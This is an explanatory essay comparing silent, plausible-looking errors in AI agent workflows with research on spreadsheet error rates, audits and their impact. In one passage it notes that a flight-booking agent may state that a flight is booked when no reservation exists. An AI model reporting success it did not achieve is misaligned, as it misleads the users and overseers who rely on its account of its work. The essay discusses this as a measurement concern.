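# Silent errors in multistep AI agent workflows, compared with the evidence on spreadsheet errors

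## Silent errors in spreadsheets and in agent workflows

A silent error is a wrong value or action that looks plausible and produces no failure signal, so the work continues with the error in it. When a failure is explicit, an error message or an empty result shows whoever is watching that something needs fixing.

Researchers have counted silent errors in spreadsheets since the 1980s, and the question of how common they are now arises for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools (a search engine, a database, a program that runs code) and using their results. It may take dozens of steps between the request and the result, and often nobody reads them.

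### Formulas and steps

Some cells in a spreadsheet hold typed numbers or labels, and others hold formulas that compute values from other cells. For example, cell C10 might add up C2 to C9, C12 might multiply C10 by a tax rate, and a total on another sheet might include C12. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, calls such chains cascades. A hundred cells can form one cascade of 100 or 25 cascades of four, and a mistake early in a cascade usually reaches the value at its end.

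Excel displays an error value when it cannot resolve a formula, such as #DIV/0! for a division by zero. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, mention eight kinds of error value. These are explicit failures, and most developers probably fix them while they are still building the spreadsheet. But Excel displays no error value if a SUM formula that should add eight amounts adds only seven. The cell shows a total that is too low but looks like any other, and the tax in C12 is too low as well.

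An agent builds its chain as it goes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark for agents in online retail, describe the loop as follows. At step $t$ the agent has the user's request, a set of tools and the history so far, $h_t$. From these it picks an action $a_t$: call a tool, reason some more, or stop. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as the answer to a database query. The action and the observation both go onto the end of the history:

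$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $\oplus$ means "append", and the next step starts from the longer history. The harness is the software that runs the tool calls and returns the results. Nothing in the loop checks that $o_t$ is true.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A profile tool should return "local sports" as the user's interest, but after an update that gives too much weight to one word, it returns "blockchain". The label is plausible and has the right format, so the agent continues as if the user were a blockchain enthusiast. If the tool had returned an error message instead, the failure would have been explicit, and the agent could have tried again or looked elsewhere.

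In that example the tool is at fault, but an agent can also introduce the error itself. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, includes an agent that had to pay staff every two weeks but paid the full monthly salary twice a month. Every formula in such a workbook calculates without an error message. An agent's actions can also fail silently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an agent's work from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by stating that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

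This matters for anyone who reads an agent's logs. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), another test of agents on business spreadsheets, defines an "effective step" as one that runs without errors such as a failed tool call or crashed code. This is a reasonable measure of efficiency but not of correctness, since a step that writes the seven-amount SUM into a cell counts as effective.

### What to count

Spreadsheet error rates differ partly because researchers count different things. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) describe a SUM formula in cell D46 that points to the wrong range and also appears in E46, F46 and G46. They record one error instance, meaning one conceptual mistake, and four error cells.

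Turning this into a rate requires a denominator. Suppose the workbook has 100 formula cells and no other mistakes, and its developer wrote only 20 of those formulas and copied the rest. Each of the 20 is a unique formula, which represents one decision by the developer, however many copies it has.

| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 error cells | 100 formula cells | 4% |
| 1 error instance | 100 formula cells | 1% |
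| 1 error instance | 20 unique formulas | 5% |
| 1 workbook with an error | 1 workbook | 100% |

All four figures are correct. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010) defines the cell error rate as the number of cells with errors divided by the number of cells with formulas, which would give 4%. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, also uses the term "cell error rate" for the result of a stricter rule from his experiments with Richard Halverson. That rule counts an error only in the cell where it occurred, not in its copies or in the cells that depend on it, and would give 1%. The last row is the model-level error rate, the share of spreadsheets that contain at least one error ("model" here means the spreadsheet, not an AI).

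The gap can be wider in real workbooks. In 50 workbooks from working organizations, Powell and colleagues found 483 error instances and 4,855 error cells, or about ten cells per instance. Counting cells instead of instances can therefore raise an error rate tenfold, even with the same definition of an error. The number of unique formulas also depends on the software used to count them. Two commercial programs reported medians of 105 and 193 unique formulas per workbook for the same 50 workbooks, because they identify copied formulas differently.

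These rates don't measure whether errors did any harm. For example, a formula that refers to the wrong cell still gives the correct result as long as that cell holds the same number as the right one. The impact share is the fraction of undetected errors that change a result someone uses.

The corresponding units for agents are the step, the run and the deliverable. A run is one complete execution of a workflow, from request to delivered result, and a deliverable is whatever the user receives, such as a workbook, a memo or a booking. For example, in a run of 30 steps, an agent might pick up last year's exchange rate at step 4, use it in ten later steps, and deliver a workbook and a memo that both rely on it. One step introduced an error, 11 steps contain a wrong value, and the run and both deliverables have failed. The step error rate is the chance that a step *introduces* an error, so only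 step 4 counts, much as in Panko's rule for cells. However, a step is a less uniform unit than a cell, because one tool call may write a single number and another may run a script that fills an entire sheet.

### Three ways of studying spreadsheet errors

In a development experiment, participants build a spreadsheet to solve a word problem, and the researcher compares the result with a known solution. The best-known problem is the Wall Task, which Panko designed so that nobody could blame errors on a lack of accounting or other specialist knowledge. It asks for the cost of building two kinds of wall. A crew of two works three eight-hour days on either kind, so each wall takes 48 hours of labor. Someone who forgets the size of the crew gets 24 hours and half the labor cost, and nothing on the sheet looks odd. According to Panko, almost all the omissions in one experiment involved leaving out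 the crew members, the days or the hours.

In laboratory experiments, people make natural errors while working on a task, and the researcher knows the right answer, so this design is good for measuring how often people go wrong per formula. The experiments are a much weaker guide to spreadsheets in use. Laboratory spreadsheets are small, one person usually builds them in a short time, and hardly anyone uses them afterwards. Spreadsheets in organizations are larger, and people may find some of the errors through repeated use. Powell and colleagues warn against applying error rates from one setting to the other, because nobody has established how much the differences matter.

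In a detection experiment, the researcher plants errors in a finished spreadsheet (seeded errors) and asks participants to find them, often by code inspection, which means reading every formula in turn. Because the researcher knows how many errors there are, they can calculate the detection rate, which is the share of existing errors that an inspection finds. The experiment can't show how often errors arise, because the researcher chose how many to plant. The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors, so inspectors would probably score higher if the researcher planted more typing mistakes and fewer subtle omissions.

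In an audit, an expert examines spreadsheets that an organization already uses and records the errors. The auditor has no answer key, so an audit counts only the errors found and cannot measure its residual error, meaning the errors that remain after all checks. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) makes this criticism of Powell and colleagues' audit of 50 workbooks, noting that the inspectors spent a mean of 3.25 hours on each and may have missed many of the errors that software cannot flag. Powell and colleagues had never claimed that their method would find every error.

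Access to the developers of a spreadsheet can also raise or lower the number of errors auditors count. In the 50-workbook audit, the auditors could not question the developers, and they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), a later study of 25 workbooks, did include interviews with the developers. The researchers raised 381 issues, of which only 117 turned out to be errors. An auditor's list of suspected errors can therefore considerably overstate the problem. Even with the developers' help, auditors cannot check some things, such as undocumented input data or whether a model answers the right question.

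Research on agents uses similar designs. A benchmark that gives agents a task and checks the result against a known answer is a development experiment with agents as the participants. RITE is closer to a detection experiment. Zhang and colleagues replay a recorded workflow up to a chosen point, insert the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an overt failure, and then let the agent continue. Every agent therefore encounters the same seeded error at the same point. In many agent studies, the grader is a model judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's work. The judge has its own detection rate, a complication that the older spreadsheet work did not have.

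### Why compare them

In both cases people without a testing routine produce long chains of calculation whose wrong results look like right ones.

The evidence on spreadsheet testing is fairly direct. Most of the 25 developers whom Powell and colleagues interviewed "did no testing as such". Some knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but kept it because the answer seemed acceptable. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) attributes the lack of testing to how easy spreadsheets are to use, since people can build complex models with little training in computing and see no direct link between testing or documentation and their models' success.

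The evidence on agents is thinner. The announcement of Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an online session for companies that build on its models, states that most teams shipping agents cannot tell whether a new model improves their product. It gives no figures, and Anthropic has an interest in the subject. The claim also concerns product teams, who presumably test more than an office worker who asks an agent for a budget.

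Others have made this comparison. *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* (2023) gave ChatGPT the Wall Task because the task was already a benchmark for human spreadsheet errors. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer tool. When asked for cell formulas, the tool produced a spreadsheet without any. After a follow-up prompt, it produced a model that the experimenters called perfect. They ran only a handful of trials, so the results are weak evidence about error rates.

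Two essays from February 2026 make the broader argument. *Agents and the Hidden Cost of Making Things Easier* (2026), on the blog of the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, includes a section called "Agents Are the New Excel". It describes how a spreadsheet used for Britain's COVID testing data reached its maximum number of rows, so new results went uncounted and nobody noticed right away. The essay is mainly about the difficulty of handing over a clever workflow that no colleague understands. Davies (2026), in *snobby about excel*, begins with what IT departments call end-user computing, which is software that people build for themselves outside the department's control. Davies argues that Excel limits the damage because workbooks become unmanageable beyond a certain size and people call in professionals. AI coding tools may remove that limit.

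In his introduction to Davies's essay, the economist Brad DeLong writes that serious professionals always had a rule: they could tinker in Excel for themselves, but anything real had to be rebuilt and checked. The audits do not support this very well. Powell and colleagues found a major financial firm calculating tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that were hard to understand and prone to error. Neither Davies nor DeLong uses the counts from decades of spreadsheet research, which can make the comparison more definite than an analogy.

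The two systems also differ. An ordinary formula gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same, and a wrong one stays in its cell until somebody changes it. An agent may take a different route on each run, so its mistake may not recur. Agents can also reread and correct their work partway through, and they can send messages or change records. People make the errors in the older studies, while language models, which do not get tired or mistype as people do, make many of the errors in the newer ones. Since agents now build spreadsheets, one workbook can contain errors from both its formulas and the agent's steps.

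## How often a single formula is wrong

People who build a spreadsheet in a laboratory experiment get about 4% of its cells wrong. Audits of spreadsheets that organizations use mostly give rates between 0.4% and 3%. The researchers counted different things, so these figures don't show that office workers are more careful than the students in the experiments.

### Laboratory experiments

Panko averages 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for a variety of tasks. The mean cell error rate is 3.9%.

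*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists error rates from 1.1% to 17% across studies of finished spreadsheets by people working alone. The rates vary partly because the tasks differ. Undergraduates got 2.1% and 2.2% of cells wrong in two studies that used the Wall Task, and 5.6% in a task that required working out income from revenues and expenses. The highest rates, 7% to 17%, come from two experiments by Janvrin and Morrison, who looked only at cells that link one worksheet to another.

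The error rate also depends on when the researcher counts. Two studies of experienced developers report 9.3% and 21%, but these figures include mistakes that the developers had not yet had a chance to correct. Panko puts the error rate at about 10% when a formula is first entered and at half that or less once the draft is complete, because people catch most of these mistakes as they work. Powell and colleagues compare this to typing, where a typist may get 5% to 10% of keystrokes wrong but far fewer than 1% of the characters in the finished document. The 3.9% is therefore best read as a rate for spreadsheets that are finished but not tested.

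In two experiments, people working in groups made fewer errors than individuals. In one, the cell error rate was 4.6% for individuals and 1.0% for groups of three. In an earlier one, it was 5.6% for individuals, 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. The samples were small, with 15 groups of three and 11 groups of four.

Panko and Halverson sorted the errors that change a result into three types. A mechanical error is a slip such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. A logic error is a formula that uses the wrong method or expresses the right one incorrectly, and an omission leaves out something the model needs. In one of their experiments, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. In the Wall Task, 44% were logic errors, 53% were omissions and only 3% were mechanical. For a third set of spreadsheets, 82 people each prepared a projected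 income statement, and 41% of the errors were mechanical. Panko attributes more than half of these mechanical errors to lapses of memory, such as losing track of a series of unit costs. The mix evidently depends on the task, so these percentages may not hold for other spreadsheets.

When a spreadsheet task has a known solution, researchers at least agree on what is wrong. In one experiment, two researchers independently checked the participants' spreadsheets and identified the same 209 errors. They disagreed only about how to classify one mistake, made by three participants, who added expenses to revenues instead of subtracting them.

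### Spreadsheets in use

Some field audits cover very few spreadsheets. In 1995 Hicks and two other inspectors examined a capital budgeting spreadsheet that a large company was about to use. They found 45 errors, a cell error rate of 1.2%. Lukasic rebuilt two spreadsheets in a financial modeling language and found error rates of 2.2% and 2.5%. Butler, who worked on audits for the British tax authority, reported a rate of 0.4% for seven spreadsheets that businesses had submitted with their taxes. Butler counted only errors large enough to require an additional tax payment, and Panko thinks the method probably missed most errors anyway.

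*A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context*, by Clermont and colleagues, reports errors in 3.03% of the non-empty cells in three large workbooks from one company, with rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7% in the individual workbooks. Most of these cells contained risky practices rather than wrong numbers. According to Powell and colleagues, only 241 of the 1,832 error cells, or 0.4% of the non-empty cells, contained quantitative errors, which make a value wrong.

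Panko's summary, first published in 1998 and later updated, gives a higher field rate of 5.2%. Powell and colleagues show that this average comes mostly from one source. Of the 43 spreadsheets it covers, 30 are project finance models that Lawrence and Lee described in 2004, with a rate of 6.9%. But that rate is the share of unique formulas about which auditors raised an issue with the developer, and Lawrence and Lee did not explain how an issue relates to an error. The auditors were also reviewing first versions, which went through an average of six revisions before the models were complete.

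The 5.2% average is not a sound estimate for finished spreadsheets. The average is 1.3% for the 13 spreadsheets other than those 30 models. In the study of 25 workbooks by Powell's group, fewer than a third of the issues auditors flagged turned out to be errors. If the same proportion held for the 30 models, their average would fall from 6.9% to about 2%.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | Rate | What the rate counts |
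|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 1 | 1.2% | Errors that three inspectors found |
| Lukasic | 2 | 2.2%, 2.5% | Errors that emerged from rebuilding the model |
| Butler | 7 | 0.4% | Errors that required more tax, per formula cell |
| Clermont and colleagues | 3 | 3.0% | Wrong values and risky practices, per non-empty cell |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 6.9% | Issues with first versions, per unique formula |
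| Powell and colleagues | 50 | 1.8% | Wrong formulas and risky practices, per formula cell |

### The Dartmouth audit

The last row is the 50-workbook audit by Powell, Baker and Lawson at Dartmouth College, the largest and best documented of these audits. The group collected a non-random sample of spreadsheets from organizations such as consulting companies, a bank and a state agency, and from the web. The workbooks ranged from 25 formulas to more than 63,000, with a median of 1,294. The auditors were business and engineering students or recent graduates who had used Excel for several years. They ran two commercial auditing programs, then read the remaining formulas themselves.

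The study examined 270,722 formulas and classified 4,855 cells as errors, a rate of 1.79%. A few workbooks strongly influence this rate. One contained 1,711 of the error cells (35%), and the largest workbook contributed nearly a quarter of all the formulas. A similar sample without those workbooks could easily have given a noticeably different rate.

Powell and colleagues divide the errors into six types:

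| Type | Meaning | Error instances | Error cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | A number typed into a formula | 182 | 2,111 |
| Reference | A formula refers to the wrong cell or cells | 159 | 1,074 |
| Logic | A formula uses incorrect logic | 106 | 1,389 |
| Copy/paste | Misuse of copying makes a formula wrong | 17 | 206 |
| Omission | A formula leaves out a factor | 13 | 65 |
| Data input | Someone entered the wrong data | 6 | 10 |
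| Total | | 483 | 4,855 |

Hard-coding, the largest type, is also the most debatable. Suppose the sales tax is 7% and a developer writes `=B4*0.07` instead of referring to a cell that holds the tax rate. The result is correct today. If the tax rises to 8% and someone updates that cell, the formula will still use 7%, and nothing on the sheet will show it. Panko therefore classifies hard-coding as a qualitative error, one that makes later mistakes more likely without making any current value wrong. Teo and Tan found some evidence of this effect in an experiment where students who had typed numbers into their formulas made more errors when they later had to change the assumptions.

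Typing a number directly into a formula is not always bad practice. Powell and colleagues give the example of multiplying last year's sales by one plus the growth rate, where few people would object to the 1. Auditors have to judge which numbers are likely to change, and they may disagree.

The Dartmouth group has also given a rate of 0.8%, using a definition that leaves out poor practice. Most of the gap between this and the 1.79% rate comes from hard-coding. Removing the 2,111 cells with hard-coding from the published counts leaves 2,744 error cells, or 1.0% of the formulas, so the 0.8% rate must exclude some other doubtful cells. For silent errors in the sense of values that are already wrong, about 1% is a better estimate than 1.79%. The 1.79% rate is more relevant to a workbook that people will keep updating.

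The small number of omissions suggests that the audit missed errors. Omissions made up between 21% and 53% of errors in the laboratory experiments, but the Dartmouth auditors recorded only 13 among 483 instances. The laboratory definition is broader, covering anything missing from the model and not only a factor missing from a formula. Auditors who see only the finished workbook also have little chance of noticing a cost that the developer forgot. If omissions had made up 31% of the errors in these workbooks too, excluding hard-coding, there would have been about 130.

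The other types do not match the laboratory categories well. A researcher who watches someone build a spreadsheet can see a finger slip, but an auditor who later finds the wrong formula may mistake it for an error in logic. Powell and colleagues therefore classify errors by what is visible in the workbook, and they warn that careful researchers can still disagree about whether a cell contains an error.

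### Errors per decision

Copied formulas also make published error rates hard to compare. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) points out that readers often cannot tell whether a rate refers to all cells, formula cells or unique formulas. In a typical sample of workbooks that its author had reviewed, each workbook contained 3,000 to 150,000 formula cells but only 35 to 350 unique formulas. An error rate of 1% would mean 30 to 1,500 wrong cells per workbook if it applied to formula cells, but at most three or four mistakes if it applied to unique formulas.

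Whether copies are counted affects the comparison between laboratory and field. Under Panko and Halverson's rule, which ignores copies, the 483 error instances in the Dartmouth workbooks amount to 0.18% of the formulas, less than a twentieth of the laboratory average of 3.9%. The industrial workbooks give a similar result. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* groups their 1,832 error cells into 109 classes of error, a number equal to 0.18% of the non-empty cells.

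Most of the laboratory spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, which left much less room for copying than in the Dartmouth workbooks, where most formulas are copies. Those copies increase the denominator of the error rate without adding decisions. A fairer comparison would divide the 483 instances by the number of unique formulas. Powell and colleagues do not give that total, and the two programs' medians of 105 and 193 unique formulas per workbook allow only a rough estimate.

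Among the 47 workbooks with errors, the median number of error instances was seven. Dividing seven by 193 or 105 unique formulas gives an estimated error rate of 3.6% or 6.7% for a typical workbook.

Another way is to estimate the total number of unique formulas. The median workbook had 1,294 formulas, of which about one in seven or one in twelve was unique, depending on the program. If this ratio held for all 270,722 formulas, roughly 40,000 or 22,000 would be unique, and the 483 instances would be 1.2% or 2.2% of those.

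The second estimate is almost certainly too low, because large workbooks rely more on copied formulas. At the same ratio, the largest workbook would have about 5,200 unique formulas by one program's count and 9,500 by the other's, but the most they found in any workbook were 1,685 and 4,081. The first estimate is also inexact, because the workbook with the median number of errors may not have the median number of formulas.

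The published figures don't support an estimate much more precise than a few percent per unique formula. This includes hard-coding, which accounts for 182 of the 483 instances, and excluding it would lower all these estimates by more than a third. Even so, the rate per decision is much closer to the laboratory average than 0.18% is, and copying probably explains most of the apparent gap.

Wrong formulas do not seem to be copied much more widely than correct ones. The Dartmouth errors averaged ten cells each, between the seven and twelve formulas per unique formula in the median workbook. In the industrial audit, the average group of copies contained 5.1 formulas, while the average class of error covered about 17 cells. But two thirds of those error cells came from 16 cases in which cells held constants instead of formulas. The remaining classes averaged between six and seven cells.

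The number of unique formulas is therefore the better starting point for estimating the number of mistakes in a workbook. Copying a formula down another thousand rows adds a thousand formula cells but hardly any new decisions. Copying still carries some risk, as the 17 copy/paste errors show, and Panko notes that it can introduce errors when the formula changes in complex ways from cell to cell.

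### Whether there is a normal human error rate

Panko argues that these rates are what research on human error would lead us to expect. In the 1980s, researchers in different fields found that people made errors at nearly the same rate on tasks of similar difficulty. They expressed this as a base error rate, the average number of errors per 100 actions over a long period. The rate is usually between 1% and 5% for simple but nontrivial tasks, such as writing text, calculating or writing a program statement, and about 0.5% for something as easy as flipping a switch.

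Panko's best evidence outside spreadsheets comes from software companies, where programmers inspect one another's code and record the errors. More than 6,000 inspections in industry found errors in 1.9% of lines. The National Software Quality Experiment found 2.0%, and 2,500 inspections at Cisco found 3.2%. At AT&T the rate was 3.7% across 2.5 million lines. The laboratory average for spreadsheets is just above these figures and within the range of 1% to 5%.

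The agreement is suggestive, but the units differ. A line of code may do more or less than a spreadsheet formula, and inspections count only the errors that inspectors find, so the true rates for software must be higher. A range of 1% to 5% would also fit many different results. The evidence gives a stronger reason to doubt very low rates. Software companies do reduce errors to 0.1% to 0.3% of lines, but Panko cites those figures for code that has been through several stages of testing, unlike most spreadsheets.

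If the error rate reflects how human attention and memory work, experience should not help much, and the studies mostly support this. Panko and Sprague gave the Wall Task to undergraduates, to MBA students with little spreadsheet experience and to MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. Their cell error rates were 2.2%, 2.1% and 1.1%, respectively. Panko reports that the differences were not statistically significant. But the experienced students made about half as many errors per cell, and there were only 17 of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

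If experience halved the error rate, that would fit the research on other tasks. Panko reproduces a table by Swain and Guttman (1983) in which novices make at most twice as many errors as people with more than six months' practice, and further practice helps little. Stress has a larger effect. On tasks that require diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies a skilled person's error rate by five. A stressed expert may therefore make more errors than a relaxed beginner, although nobody seems to have tested this with spreadsheets.

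Powell and colleagues agree that errors are common, but they object to the averages. Studies define errors differently or not at all, and many don't explain how the auditors looked for errors or what kinds of spreadsheets they examined. Three of the seven sources behind Panko's field summary were unpublished. Powell's group concludes that nobody can yet give managers a reliable figure for how common errors are.

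Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, also quote a range of 1% to 5% for the average error rates in the literature. Panko takes this range as a sign that people make errors at a similar rate whatever they are working on, while Powell and colleagues attribute the variation within it to differences in definitions and methods. Both explanations can be right. The experiments, which use tasks with known solutions, give good reason to expect at least one mistake in every hundred formulas that an unaided person writes. But the field audits cannot establish whether the rate in a particular office is 1% or 5%, because counting hard-coded numbers or copied formulas differently changes the result by as much as the whole range.

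## How often a whole spreadsheet is wrong, and how often it matters

Even a developer who gets only one formula in a hundred wrong will probably leave an error in a workbook with hundreds of formulas. Let $p$ be the chance that any one formula is wrong, so that $1-p$ is the chance that it is right. If mistakes are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all $n$ formulas are right is $1-p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one error:

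$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For example, at a cell error rate of 2%, the chance that 25 chained cells are all correct is $0.98^{25}$, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one error.

| Cell error rate | 25 chained cells | 100 chained cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |

Panko plots the same relationship and argues that even a tenth of these error rates would be too high for any company. In a spreadsheet with 100 cells, error rates of 0.1% to 0.5% per cell give a 10% to 39% chance of at least one error.

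How the cells are linked affects how many results an error spoils. If 100 cells form a single chain and 1% of cells are wrong, the value at the end has a 63% chance of being wrong, assuming every error reaches it. If the same cells form 25 chains of four, the chance that at least one of the 25 final values is wrong is still 63%, but someone who needs only one particular value has just a 4% chance of getting a wrong one.

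$n$ should count only unique formulas, since copies are not separate chances to make a mistake. The actuary Louise Pryor calculates that if 1% of unique formulas are wrong, 78% of workbooks with 150 unique formulas would contain an error, as would 97% of those with 350. Workbooks of this size are common. Panko cites a count of 20.3 million formula cells in 9,120 spreadsheets from the energy company Enron, an average of about 2,200 each. In the Dartmouth audit, the median share of unique formulas was 10% by one program's count and about 25% by another's. At those shares, the average Enron spreadsheet would have roughly 220 to 550 unique formulas.

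### What the audits found

Panko's table of close inspections covers 85 spreadsheets, of which 80 contained errors.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| KPMG | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Lukasic | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Butler | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Total | 85 | 80 | 94% |

Researchers still cite this total. The 94% comes from six studies covering 85 spreadsheets, but *Kale* (2026), a paper on a new spreadsheet system, attributes it to "85 intensive inspection studies", which is Panko's own wording.

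Including the 30 project finance models from Lawrence and Lee is as questionable here as it was for the cell error rate, because the auditors counted issues with first versions. But leaving them out makes little difference, since 50 of the other 55 spreadsheets (91%) had errors.

Panko takes the 94% as a sign that the compounding formula and error rates of 1% to 5% describe real spreadsheets. The audits fit those rates, but they would also fit much lower ones. Lawrence and Lee's models had an average of 2,182 unique formulas. At that size, an error rate of 0.1% would leave 89% of models with at least one error. Nearly all workbooks this large will be wrong at any plausible error rate, so the share of wrong workbooks is a poor measure of how careful their developers were.

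Panko's average also leaves out audits from before 1995, on the grounds that auditing methods later improved. Some of those audits found errors in a much smaller share of spreadsheets. Cragg and King found errors in only five of 20 spreadsheets from ten companies, but a single auditor spent an average of two hours on each. Butler reported errors in 10.7% of 273 small-business tax returns, counting only errors that required more tax. A quick inspection or a narrow definition of an error can evidently greatly reduce the share.

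The two Dartmouth studies are better documented. In the larger one, Powell and colleagues found errors in 47 of 50 workbooks, again 94%. This count includes hard-coded numbers, and the published results do not show how many of the 47 contained nothing worse. In the smaller study, of 25 workbooks, they ignored most hard-coding and confirmed each error with the developer. They found errors in 16 workbooks, or 64%.

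None of these samples was random. Pryor points out that the bias could go either way, because auditors may have received the spreadsheets that organizations considered most important and had built most carefully, or the ones that someone already suspected. Auditors also miss errors, so all of these shares are too low.

The sample of 25 probably leaned toward good spreadsheets. Five organizations agreed to take part, and five volunteers in each chose one workbook to submit. The researchers asked for workbooks the volunteers had developed within the past year and understood well, with no broken links to other files. Powell and colleagues call the sample representative, but a volunteer with several workbooks to choose from is unlikely to submit the worst. The difference between 94% and 64% therefore reflects the choice of workbooks as well as the stricter definition of an error.

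### Errors cluster

The compounding formula treats errors as independent and equally likely in every formula cell. Laboratory experiments give a rough test of this because the researchers know the right answers. Most of the spreadsheets in these experiments had 25 to 50 cells. At the average cell error rate of 3.9%, the compounding formula predicts that 63% to 86% of spreadsheets that size would contain an error. In the experiments that Powell and colleagues reviewed, the share with errors ranged from 24% to 86%. The prediction matches the top of that range, but some groups of participants produced many more correct spreadsheets than predicted.

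The audits show a larger discrepancy. When $n$ is large and $p$ is small, the chance of no errors is close to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number of errors per workbook. The 50 Dartmouth workbooks contained 483 error instances, an average of 9.66 each. If errors were independent and every workbook had the same expected number, the share of clean workbooks would be

$$e^{-9.66} \approx 0.00006$$

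or about 0.006%, one workbook in 16,000. In fact three of the 50 were clean, which is 6%.

The same calculation fails for the 25 workbooks. They contained 117 errors, an average of 4.68 each, so fewer than 1% should have been error-free, but nine (36%) were. The errors were very unevenly distributed. The median workbook had one, while two workbooks had 22 and 44, together more than half the total.

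Differences in size explain part of this. The Dartmouth workbooks ranged from 9 to 1,685 unique formulas by one program's count. A developer who gets 2% of formulas wrong has an 83% chance of writing nine formulas without an error, so the three clean workbooks may have been clean because they were small.

Error rates also differ between workbooks of similar size. In Lawrence and Lee's models, the share of unique formulas with issues ranged from 3.1% to 22.5%. According to Pryor, the smallest model had the highest rate.

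Some of the variation comes from the organization. One participant in the study of 25, a small consulting company, submitted five workbooks in which the auditors found no errors. Powell and colleagues called them "works of art" and credited highly educated employees and a culture that demanded excellence. Another organization submitted two clean workbooks, one with four errors, and the two with 22 and 44 errors. Its best and worst work came from offices a few miles apart, so differences within an organization can be as large as those between organizations.

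Luck is an unlikely explanation for the consulting company's five clean workbooks. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, assumes that 25% of spreadsheets are free of errors and calculates a chance of about 0.1% that all five in a sample would be clean. But Croll singled out this company because its workbooks were clean, so that figure overstates how surprising the result is. If the nine clean workbooks were distributed at random, one of the five organizations would get five of them about 1.2% of the time. Croll suspects that the company had a rigorous development process, but neither paper documents one. The papers also don't give the sizes of individual workbooks, so this company's may have been smaller.

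When errors cluster in certain workbooks, a smaller share of workbooks is wrong, but the number of errors stays the same. Suppose 100 workbooks each contain 100 unique formulas, and an average of 2% of the formulas are wrong. There will be about 200 errors however they are distributed.

| Error rates | Workbooks with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 2% in every workbook | 87% |
| 0.5% in half, 3.5% in the other half | 68% |
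| 0% in half, 4% in the other half | 49% |

A workbook with 44 errors counts as one wrong workbook, just like a workbook with one error. When errors are concentrated in a few workbooks, more of the others are clean. Putting an average error rate into the compounding formula therefore overstates the share of wrong workbooks whenever the rate varies between workbooks. The Dartmouth audit found an average of 9.66 errors per workbook, but its share of clean workbooks is what the formula would give for an average of 2.8.

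Because errors cluster, finding one in a workbook also suggests that there are others. Of the 16 workbooks with confirmed errors, 12 had more than one. Errors may be even more concentrated than these counts suggest. Powell and colleagues found some workbooks so chaotic that they were nearly impossible to audit, and auditors would miss the most errors in those.

### How many errors change a result

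The study of 25 workbooks is also the best evidence on whether errors matter. Two researchers audited each workbook independently, pooled their findings and discussed every issue with the developer. They then corrected each confirmed error separately and recorded how much the correction changed the most important cell affected.

The auditors raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors. Correcting the error changed a result in 70 of those 117 cases (60%).

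Other figures circulate because of misprints. The paper by Powell and colleagues gives 117 errors in one sentence and 177 in the next. Croll, who reproduced the results, gives 177 errors, 79 of them with an effect. But the table of individual workbooks adds up to 117 errors, 70 of them with an effect, and Croll's copy shows the same totals. The 47 errors reported as having no effect also fit only a total of 117.

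The errors that had no effect were often references to the wrong cell, where that cell held the same value as the right one. For example, a formula for June that uses May's tax rate gives the correct tax until the two rates differ, so an audit can only record the effect an error has at the time of the audit.

People can also keep an error harmless by working around it. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes a spreadsheet that set the position of the starting barrier for the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race. Experienced staff knew that its figures needed an informal correction. After they left, nobody made the correction, and the 2026 race was about 37 meters too short.

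The share of errors that had an effect was about the same in the two worst workbooks (39 of 66, or 59%) as in the others (31 of 51, or 61%). It ranged from 47% to 74% across the four organizations with errors, although one of them had only seven errors.

The 60% figure is probably too high as a measure of errors that change a result someone uses. Many of the workbooks calculated hundreds or thousands of results with no obvious key output, so the researchers had to judge which cell to measure. Developers sometimes told them that a result was unimportant or no longer used. But the count leaves out mistakes in formulating the problem, which Powell and colleagues think may be among the most consequential.

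The share also applies only to errors that survive in finished workbooks. Powell and colleagues suggest that developers watch the key outputs and correct errors that affect them, while harmless errors go unnoticed and remain. If so, a larger share of the errors in a first draft would matter.

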